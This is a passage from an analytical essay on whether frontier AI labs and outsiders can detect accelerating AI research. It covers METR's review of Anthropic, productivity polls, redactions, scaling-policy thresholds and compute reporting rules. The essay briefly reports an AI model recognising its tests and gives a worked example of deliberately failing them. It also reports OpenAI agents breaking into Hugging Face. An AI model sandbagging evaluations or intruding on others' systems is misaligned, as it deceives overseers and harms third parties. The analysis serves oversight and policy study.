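This could make the acceleration look larger than it is, so METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. However, METR also saw evidence that AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening. The index could therefore also understate the acceleration.

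Looking at only one company affects the result more than the unreleased models do. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which removes more than half of the measured acceleration. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. If so, and if the gains since October 2025 are correct, the earlier pace must have been about 1.36 times what the records show (1.9 / 1.4). The other is that Anthropic prepares its models less for benchmarks than its rivals do. In that case, the rivals' scores partly reflect practice for the tests, and 1.9 may be the better guide to Anthropic's progress.

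The choice of earlier period matters too, because METR thinks that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The arrival of reasoning models could be one cause, since Epoch AI had found that they improved two to three times as fast as other models. If Anthropic progressed at the slow rate for half of the earlier period, and at the fast rate for the other half and ever since, its recent progress would be 1.33 to 1.5 times as fast as its earlier progress, even if AI had not sped up anyone's research. However, METR's main comparison starts in March 2024, almost exactly when the whole frontier accelerated on Epoch's figures, so METR is not simply comparing the present with the slower years before that.

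A sceptic could start with the ratio of 1.4 for all developers, attribute the rest to reasoning models, and conclude that little acceleration is left for AI to explain. The two corrections may overlap, because an understated past is one way to get a slow baseline, so it would be wrong to apply both in full. Still, the published index figures can't rule the argument out. METR's staff knew about both problems, and most of them settled on a factor of about two anyway. They also had evidence about computation and about how Anthropic does its research, most of which is not public.

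### Computation or AI?

METR is confident that the growth rate of Anthropic's training compute did not increase. If training compute grew fivefold in each of two years, it would contribute about the same gain in capability each year, so it could not explain why the second year's gain was twice as large.

This is the finding outsiders most clearly lacked. Todd had no way to test one of his two preferred explanations for Mythos, an unusually large increase in compute. METR's finding makes compute a poor explanation for the acceleration over the whole year, though Anthropic could still have used an exceptional amount for Mythos. METR gives the conclusion without the figures, so nobody outside can apply it to individual models.

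According to uncutnews.ch, METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely. Research tends to give diminishing returns, and progress depends heavily on growing compute. If compute is not growing faster, some other input has to grow very quickly to double the pace of progress. The obvious candidate is work done by AI, because staff can run many copies of a model at once and each new model can do more than the last.

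METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, 80% of that increase would bring it to 1.8 times its earlier level. By Amdahl's law, discussed earlier, AI would then have to be speeding up at least 44% of the work, even if it did that part instantly. This seems possible at a company whose staff use AI for most of their programming, but it requires much more than a good coding assistant for a few teams.

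The staff METR interviewed described AI mainly as an assistant. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to ETV Bharat, and METR expects autonomous work to play a larger role soon.

The case for AI as the cause depends partly on ruling out other explanations, so it is weaker if any were missed. Anthropic might have hired better researchers, given them more chips for experiments, or found one excellent idea and applied it several times. METR saw headcounts and internal attributions of past gains, so it could look for some of these causes. It believes that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and it lists such factors among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. METR has also estimated how much of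 the speed-up came from compute, data and better algorithms. Readers could use that breakdown to judge whether 80% was reasonable, but the public version includes only the negative finding about compute.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop further progress within 12 months. It found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in the result. A reviewer who left after a month might have given a different answer, which is a reason to be careful with short visits, even when the company cooperates fully.

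### Why twelvefold productivity is weak evidence

If Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity correctly, a factor of two would look far too low. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that multiple with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, in part because staff had put little effort into them. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in May, when it reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report. It objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. To answer the question, someone has to imagine how long a month's work would have taken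 without AI, even though much of that work might not have been worth doing without it.

Even accurate answers to the staff polls would not show how fast the company was progressing. Suppose that people's own work accounts for half of the time it takes to make progress, and that the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, goes no faster. If people became six times as productive, progress would speed up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/6), or about 1.71. At 12 times, the factor would be about 1.85. Staff could therefore report that their productivity had doubled, from six times to 12, while the company sped up by only 8%. If staff reported 12 times but were really four times as productive, the company would still be 1.6 times as fast. The polls fit METR's estimate of about two, but they would also fit many others.

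Counts of code raise the same problem. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He had to assume that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. In the example above, a researcher who becomes exactly twice as productive speeds up the company by a third, which would be a real acceleration but well short of METR's main estimate.

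### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and tell readers whether its findings depended on the missing information. It also published a table showing which key evidence it could and could not discuss.

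The public version includes the AECI estimates, the general findings about compute and AI, and a summary of the types of data METR saw. Anthropic removed the detailed description of that data, the analysis of bottlenecks and, in METR's words, "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR also could not publish its more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to withhold.

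METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", given the importance of the questions. Readers can learn what METR believes and roughly what kinds of evidence it used, but they can't work through most of that evidence and reach their own conclusions.

METR found the redacted evidence more informative than the public evidence, but wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Thezvi infers from the redactions that the hidden half of the argument is the stronger one. That may be right, but the hidden evidence may not all support the same conclusion, and another competent team with the same 100 pages might have settled on 1.5.

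Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling safely, responded on the day of publication. He wrote that METR had formed its conclusions with complete independence and that many of them matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to tell exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive. Publishing them also risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic was right to make the redactions but added that it was still weighing the pros and cons.

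The roadmap argument is persuasive for withholding a specific training method, which a rival could copy within weeks. It is less persuasive for withholding a rough breakdown of the acceleration. If Anthropic had disclosed that, for instance, a third of it came from better data, rivals would have learned which area to work on without learning how to reproduce the gains. Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for commercial reasons, because the same redactions serve both. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had an unusually strong commercial interest in keeping these details private.

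Under the newer employee-level access, Anthropic has less power over what METR publishes. McCandlish described that access as separate from the November review, which began earlier.

### The response, and a test still to come

In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR concluded in a companion review that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. Some AI safety researchers and commentators accused Anthropic of contradicting itself by warning about dangerous AI while speeding up its development, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) was more concerned about how the company had described its pace to the public.

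Thezvi was not surprised by the doubling, but he was surprised that METR and many others were. He notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt follows the subject closely and had made his own estimates of Mythos's compute and of the productivity of Anthropic's staff. His much lower forecast suggests that METR's report added something to what the public knew, even though it left out most of its evidence.

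McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more dangerous models. That analysis could help if it contained figures that METR had to leave out, but another overall estimate alone would add little, because Anthropic would draw on much the same records and the same two specialists as METR.

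METR's report is good evidence that Anthropic's pace rose, and fair evidence that it roughly doubled. On the role of AI, the public has little more to go on than the opinion of a careful group that has seen the data. The report covers only one company, so OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have sped up more, less or not at all. It also has little bearing on case C, because METR set out to measure pace and its published findings do not describe the design of the unreleased models.

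Outsiders will be able to check part of the result when Anthropic releases these models or their successors. If the old pace was 15 points a year and it doubled in October 2025, Anthropic's best model a year later should be 15 points above the old trend, which would be hard to miss on a public index. If the pace instead rose to 1.4 times the old one, METR's figure for all developers, the model would be 6 points above the trend, and outsiders would probably want to see several releases before they believed the change was real. At 1.1 times, the lowest estimate, the excess would be 1.5 points and almost impossible to detect. This check works only if Anthropic releases models close to its best, and not only smaller ones trained on their outputs. A clear excess would confirm the faster pace but not its cause, because outsiders would still lack the figures on staff, computation and efficiency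 that METR used to judge how much of the increase came from AI.

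## Do the companies themselves notice in time?

Anthropic told investors in its amended S-1, filed on 2 November 2026, that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration in its own development only after it happened. If the people with all the data recognise a change late, outsiders would still learn of it late and with uncertainty even if the company disclosed everything.

### The line Anthropic drew

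*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), describes two ways to reach the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is close to case B, where the pace of progress doubles. For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline pace. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

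The hard part is choosing a baseline. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Nobody can observe the expected pace, and the fastest earlier pace depends on how long a fast period has to last to count as extended. Suppose a company used to average 15 points a year on its index, once kept up a rate of 18 for most of a year, and now gains 30. Its current pace is double its old average but only 1.67 times its earlier best. Even with perfect measurements, its staff could disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

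### How the judgement changed in 2026

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished evidence that Anthropic relied on: internal tests of AI research skills, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey whose design METR criticised.

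In its original review, in May, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a no. More seriously, its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own later tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic was therefore probably right about Opus 4.6, but research can speed up even when a model falls far short of replacing researchers. METR later estimated that the faster pace had begun about four months before the February report.

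By June, Anthropic had presented internal data in *When AI builds itself* as evidence that AI was already accelerating AI development. It added that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor.

Anthropic's August risk report came out on the 14th, covered events up to 15 July, and put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trends. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but noticeably less confidently than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

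METR later calculated from the private version of the August report that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. That is less than 2, so the public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

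Anthropic's position then changed several times within two months. Thezvi gives the figures from the Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 cards, and Zinner compares the documents from November.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| Later in the autumn | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| 2 November | First amendment to the S-1 | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
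| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the S-1 | The company has met it |

The last two rows are consistent. Anthropic wrote in the second amendment that it based its determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

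New test scores can hardly explain the whole change since September. Over seven weeks, a company gaining 30 points a year pulls ahead of one gaining 15 by only about 2 points, much less than the uncertainty in a single model's score on Epoch's public index. Anthropic must have relied at least partly on forecasts, or on a different reading of older data. Others read the same definition differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded on 6 November from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

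### What the prospectus admits

Anthropic warned in its original S-1 of 26 October that it "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until after it had happened. A week later it added that it had "in the past not identified" one in time, and kept that admission in the 10 November version.

The warning alone would be weak evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, and lawyers have good reason to include anything that might go wrong. The sentence about the past is stronger evidence because it reports something that happened, and a false statement of fact in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it is vague because, as ynet's *אנת'רופיק מזהירה* notes, Anthropic does not say which accelerations it missed or claim that AI caused them all. The speed-up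 of 2025 is an obvious candidate for one it missed.

Anthropic explains in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Suppose AI starts to speed up a company's research in January. The researchers find a better training method in March, use it in a run that ends in June, and get the first unusually high score in July. They need two more models to be confident that the pace has changed, which takes until the end of the year. Even without carelessness or secrecy, the company has been working at the faster pace for almost twelve months by the time it is sure.

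Including "or expect" in the threshold is a sensible response to this delay because it lets the company act on a forecast. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a score, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish.

### Measuring the work instead of the models

Companies could notice sooner if they measured how AI changes research while the research is going on. Anthropic grades its research work by automation level, and at level 4 Claude "leads" the work while people supervise it. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, so a more generous rater could raise the share without any change in the work.

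The 26% is also compatible with very different speeds. If people carry out 100 projects and Claude leads 35 small extra ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of the total, but the important work may go no faster. If Claude leads 26 of the original 100 projects and finishes them almost instantly, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.35. If it also helps people do the other 74 twice as fast, the speed-up is 2.7.

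OpenAI measures its use of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, in agent-workdays of eight hours' running time. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The count can rise without a matching rise in results, although Jungco (2026) remarks in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the ratio may sound like three additional researchers per person. If a researcher gives four agents the same day-long problem and keeps the best answer, the count goes up by four days for one day's result. The count also goes down when a better model finishes the same task in half the time.

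OpenAI reports other figures that have similar problems. Its median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens the agents wrote, but this is weak evidence that people still make the important decisions, because a decision to drop one line of research and triple the budget of another can fit in a sentence.

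OpenAI's most direct measure is how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. Success rates, as judged by a second AI system, generally rose between January and July. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers probably also get better at picking tasks that agents can do, which would raise the success rate even if the agents didn't improve.

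A larger difficulty is that the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. OpenAI makes this point itself, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing more code. The measures of AI activity can therefore keep rising after progress has stopped accelerating. Chan and colleagues propose additional measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of labour. This share would be harder to inflate with trivial tasks, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips for ordinary training runs.

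Asking the researchers is not a reliable substitute. In a 2025 trial, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, 16 experienced programmers worked on real tasks of their own, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is probably not evidence about Anthropic's staff in 2026. The misjudgement is more relevant, because the programmers thought AI had sped up work they had just finished when it had slowed them down.

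OpenAI wrote only that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Unlike Anthropic, it did not estimate in that publication how much faster its models were improving.

### Abilities that a training run doesn't reveal

Case A, where one strong model stays inside the company, ought to be easier for staff to notice, because they can watch the loss during training. But the loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, and a new skill may affect very few of them. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and the model's probability for the right token in those cases rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.000045, which nobody would see on a curve at around 2.

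A smooth improvement can also produce an abrupt change in what a model can do. If a task has 50 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.5% of attempts. At 97% per step it succeeds in 22%, and at 99% in 61%. On a task with five steps, the same three models score 59%, 86% and 95%. Anthropic's saturated tests matter because a company with only the short test would see scores level off near the top while the model was becoming useful for long tasks.

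Reinforcement learning adds a reward curve, but only for the tasks the developer chose. If practice on mathematics also makes a model better at designing training methods, the curve for mathematics won't show it. To detect that improvement, someone has to think of a test for it, build the test, and give the model enough run-time computation to show what it can do. OpenAI's attempt at the Navier–Stokes problem used thousands of copies of its model, far more than an ordinary test would allow.

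The model may also recognise the test. Apollo Research found signs of this in about 40% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at one setting. If a model recognised 40% of its tests and deliberately failed all of those, a true success rate of 80% would appear as 48%. Apollo's figure does not show that Astra held back, and recognising a test can also lead a model to behave better than usual. In both cases, the company measures how the model performs when it recognises a test, which may differ from how it performs on real research.

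Large, general jumps are much easier to spot, and staff noticed such jumps in Mythos and OpenAI's mathematics model during training. Companies are most likely to miss abilities that are narrow or need a lot of computation.

More testing time would help with these. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. That is much longer than the 24-hour review Mythos got, and could well be enough to find an exceptional model. It would not be enough to notice a doubling of pace, which adds only about half a point to the index in two weeks.

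### When the victim knew first

Companies can also be slow to notice what their models are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report on the incident, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. It then temporarily shut down the service it used to run training environments.

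This was a security failure, not evidence of a change in pace. But Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, which counts against the assumption that a company always knows first. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a less dramatic lapse in August, when it said it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous uses of its models.

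Such lapses may become more common as AI does more of the work. Anthropic warns in the S-1 that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its research. Its policy includes a plan to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. The records would help a company work out when its pace had changed. But people would depend on AI to read most of them, so Anthropic would first have to find out whether it could trust that AI.

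### What insiders can still rule out

Even when companies notice a discontinuity late, their internal data considerably narrows the range of possible answers. METR's estimate, for example, was well above Greenblatt's outside forecast, and METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Toner and colleagues similarly think that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, but that collecting indicators more systematically could give a significantly clearer picture.

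How much insiders know, and how soon, depends on the kind of discontinuity. In case C, where the model reasons in numbers, they know of the new design from the first experiment, but they still have to test how much harder the model is to monitor. In case A, they may need days or weeks. In case B, they may need most of a year to be sure, but will probably suspect something much earlier. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had begun the process with METR earlier in 2026 because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

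Outsiders would therefore gain more from a company's estimates than from its final conclusions. A company that waits until it is certain before announcing a doubling will announce it late. If it published its estimated pace every few months, with its uncertainty range and baseline, outsiders would share its doubts but could also see why it was concerned. If Anthropic had published a factor of 1.97 in August, with all the caveats it wanted, outsiders would have learned that the company was close to its own threshold about twelve weeks before METR told them.

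## Would compute reporting reveal a change?

A company may need most of a year to be sure that its pace has doubled, but before a training run begins, it knows roughly how much compute the run will use, because it has to reserve the chips. Compute is therefore one of the few things a developer could report early. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to estimate the total compute before they start a large pretraining run. If they expect the total to pass the legal threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

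In the notification, the developer must give the total in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how it estimated that number. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. The Commission advises including details of the architecture, data and training techniques only if the developer argues that its model should be exempt from the stricter rules, and even then does not require them.

### Counting a training run

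A developer can get the total in two ways. It can multiply chips by speed and running time, as outsiders do from satellite photographs, but with its own logs in place of guesses. Or it can count operations from the model's design. To read one token, a dense model, in which every weight takes part each time, multiplies and adds once per weight. That makes 2 operations. Learning from the token also requires a pass backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change, which takes about 4 more. With *P* weights and *D* tokens,

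pretraining ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, and generating text ≈ 2 × *P* × *D*.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts and then trains on them. If it trains on all of them, each token takes about 2 operations per weight to generate and 6 to train on, or 8 in total.

Here are two invented recipes for a model with 500 billion weights.

| | Mostly pretraining | Half reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
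| Pretraining tokens | 36 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Reinforcement-learning tokens | 3 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Total to report | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

A company that moved from the left column to the right between two releases would use five times as much compute for reinforcement learning and just over half as much for pretraining, but it would report the same total compute for both.

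The total also depends on what the developer counts. Suppose the company in the right-hand column trains on only the best of every ten attempts. Each generated token then takes 2.6 operations per weight on average, so the same 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers 46 trillion tokens of attempts. If the company counted only the compute used for learning, it would report 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning and 7.4 × 10²⁵ in total. That total is below the 10²⁶ threshold in American law, even though the model would be the same.

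### What the laws count

Three sets of rules have used training compute to decide which developers have to tell a government something.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Proposed US federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, cumulative | 10²⁶, cumulative | 10²⁶ in one training run |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts as training |
| Synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
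| Failed experiments and abandoned runs | Failed experiments don't count | Not mentioned | An abandoned run above the threshold would have counted |
| Who receives the total | The Commission | Nobody | The Commerce Department, if it asked |

The AI Act lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as compute to count, but does not mention reinforcement learning. The European Commission tells developers to count any compute that directly contributes to changing the weights, which covers reinforcement learning. It also tells them to count the compute used to generate samples they discard. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

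The Commission leaves out compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method. It also leaves out evaluations, the training of reward models, and the training of a teacher model used for distillation. These exclusions make sense for judging how dangerous one model might be, but they make a discontinuity harder to detect, since exploratory research is where a new method would come from. The guidelines are not binding, and they may have changed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions guidelines on the same subject dated 18 July 2026. These could be a revision, or the date could be a misprint for 2025.

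California's law sets a compute threshold but does not require developers to publish how much compute they used. The text in Georgetown University's AGORA database, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers use this total to determine whether the law applies to them. The reports they must then publish for each new model cover details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The law also does not mention synthetic data. If a company used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate data and another 6 × 10²⁵ to train on it, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the model was covered.

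The proposed federal rule would have revealed the most about unreleased models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training the largest models, and the department sent its first mandatory survey in January 2024. Its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required reports every quarter. A company would have had to declare any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, and any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster at the reporting threshold performs 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

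Conducting a run would have triggered the duty, even if nobody intended to sell the model. The federal duty was easier to avoid than California's in one respect, because its threshold applied to a single run, while California adds up the stages of a model's training. A company could have trained a model in several runs of 9 × 10²⁵ without declaring any of them. The department would have kept the answers confidential.

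None of this took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the rule seems to have lapsed with it.

The European threshold is still in force but outdated. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 on changing it, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵. A regulator therefore learns almost nothing about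 the frontier from knowing that a model exceeds the threshold, and has to look at how far above it the model is.

### What a total would show

Reported compute totals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos would have done much to show whether Mythos's lead came from extra compute or a better method. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a 20% increase in compute would explain less than a month of extra progress, while a fivefold increase would explain about six months. The 30% margin would have mattered little, because it shifts the expected gain by about two months at most.

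A total could also arrive early enough to help with case A, where a company keeps its strong model internal. Suppose a 100-day run ends in January. The developer has to estimate the total before the run starts, so the Commission could have the number in early October. Under the American proposal, the company would have declared the run by the previous 15 April if it had planned the run by then.

But compute alone could hardly produce the lead in case A, where the model is about a year and a half ahead of the trend. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a company without a better method would need about 135 times the usual compute. Using their separate estimates for three model families, the lowest figure is still about 60 times, and nobody could hide that many chips. Much of the lead would therefore have to come from a new method, and the model's reported compute total might look ordinary.

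The developer might not have to report the model. The AI Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. However, the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others. A model that writes the training data for the next commercial release might qualify. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that what they keep in-house is out of scope. A company could still reasonably argue that a model used only for research is out of scope.

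In case B, where the pace doubles, compute totals could mislead readers. METR found that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster. If Anthropic had published every total since 2023, readers would have seen the same steady growth as before and might have concluded that nothing had changed. To work out that Anthropic was getting more from each unit of compute, they would have had to compare the totals with benchmark scores, which arrive late. Readers who did so could still have ruled out faster compute growth as the explanation for the faster progress. METR needed eleven weeks inside the company to rule it out.

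In case C, the new design may use exactly as much compute as the old one, so a total would help only together with the number of weights (*P*) and tokens (*D*). In an ordinary dense model, compute divided by 6 × *P* × *D* is about 1. If half the layers run eight times, the ratio is 4.5, which would be very hard to explain in any other way. But many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the weights. If 5% of the weights are active and half the layers run eight times, the ratio is about 0.22, the same as for a conventional model that activates 22% of its weights. The Commission's notification asks for neither *P* nor *D*, so the only clue its staff might find is in the description of how the developer estimated the total.

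### Reporting the mix

A breakdown of compute would be more useful for case B. Chan and colleagues include the distribution of compute in their list of measures that companies could track fairly easily. They suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower figure, the share of a company's internal inference (the running of models by its own staff and systems) that goes to internally deployed models.

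| Share of compute | What a sharp rise might mean | A more ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A much larger model is coming | The company trains a new base model every year or so |
| Reinforcement learning | A new kind of recipe | More practice tasks became available |
| Experiments | A promising method, or AI running the research | New chips arrived before the next big run was ready |
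| Data generation | A strong internal model is teaching others | The company rewrites web pages with a small, cheap model |
| Internal use of models | AI is doing more of the research | Staff use more AI for routine code and email |

Every row has an innocent explanation, so a single quarter's figures would prove little. Changes in several rows at once would be more convincing. If internal use and experiments grew for three quarters in a row while the total stayed on its earlier trend, an outsider would have good reason to suspect case B before any unusual model was released.

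It is harder to judge whether a breakdown would have caught the real acceleration at Anthropic. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025. If Anthropic had published its breakdown for that quarter six months late, it would have appeared at the end of June 2026, four months before METR's report. But METR believes that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so the share for internal use may not have risen much at first. At OpenAI, agents began to work more hours than people only in the summer of 2026, so the rise in internal use would probably have shown up in the figures for the second or third quarter.

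Reinforcement learning might have been easy to miss in its early days. A method can change how a model works while using only a few per cent of the compute, and a company could have gone from 2% to 9% without leaving the lowest range on a form with ten-point ranges. Ranges that wide would still reveal a large shift, such as internal use growing from 5% to 40%, but an industry-wide average would obscure it. If one of five equally large companies made that shift and the others stayed at 5%, the average would rise to 12%, and nobody could tell whether one company had changed a lot or all of them a little.

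Companies have reasonable objections to publishing these shares. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the figures could reveal a new pretraining run well before release, and that rivals who saw a company move its chips to internal research might feel they had to do the same. They suggest publishing high-level summaries, delaying some details briefly, and reporting anything still too sensitive privately to regulators or to third parties under confidentiality agreements. A delay works well against the risk of exposing a particular run, but it does less to reduce the pressure on rivals to follow, because they would still learn of the shift and could see from later models whether it had worked.

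### Complying without revealing much

A developer could follow all of these rules honestly and still tell outsiders very little. Charnock and colleagues would accept FLOP, chip-hours or tokens, and the choice of unit alone can change the reported share of compute that a model uses. If a company's staff and systems generate 90 trillion tokens with a public model of 100 billion weights and 10 trillion with a secret one of 2 trillion weights, the secret model accounts for 10% of the tokens but 69% of the FLOP. The company could truthfully report only the 10% figure.

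The definition of an internally deployed model causes another problem. Charnock and colleagues include models that customers can also use, if the company uses them for sensitive work such as research or writing training data. This makes sense because a public model can also do damage inside a company. But a company would then report a share close to 100% whether it did all its research with last month's product or with a secret model a year and a half ahead. For case A, the form would need a separate line for models that nobody outside the company can use.

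The categories also overlap. When an agent writes practice tasks for the next model, the company could report the compute as internal use, data generation or reinforcement learning. Moving such work from one category to another would make the reported shares jump even if the chips were doing the same work, and it could also hide a real change. A regulator would need to fix the categories in advance and, whenever they changed, ask for earlier figures to be restated under the new ones.

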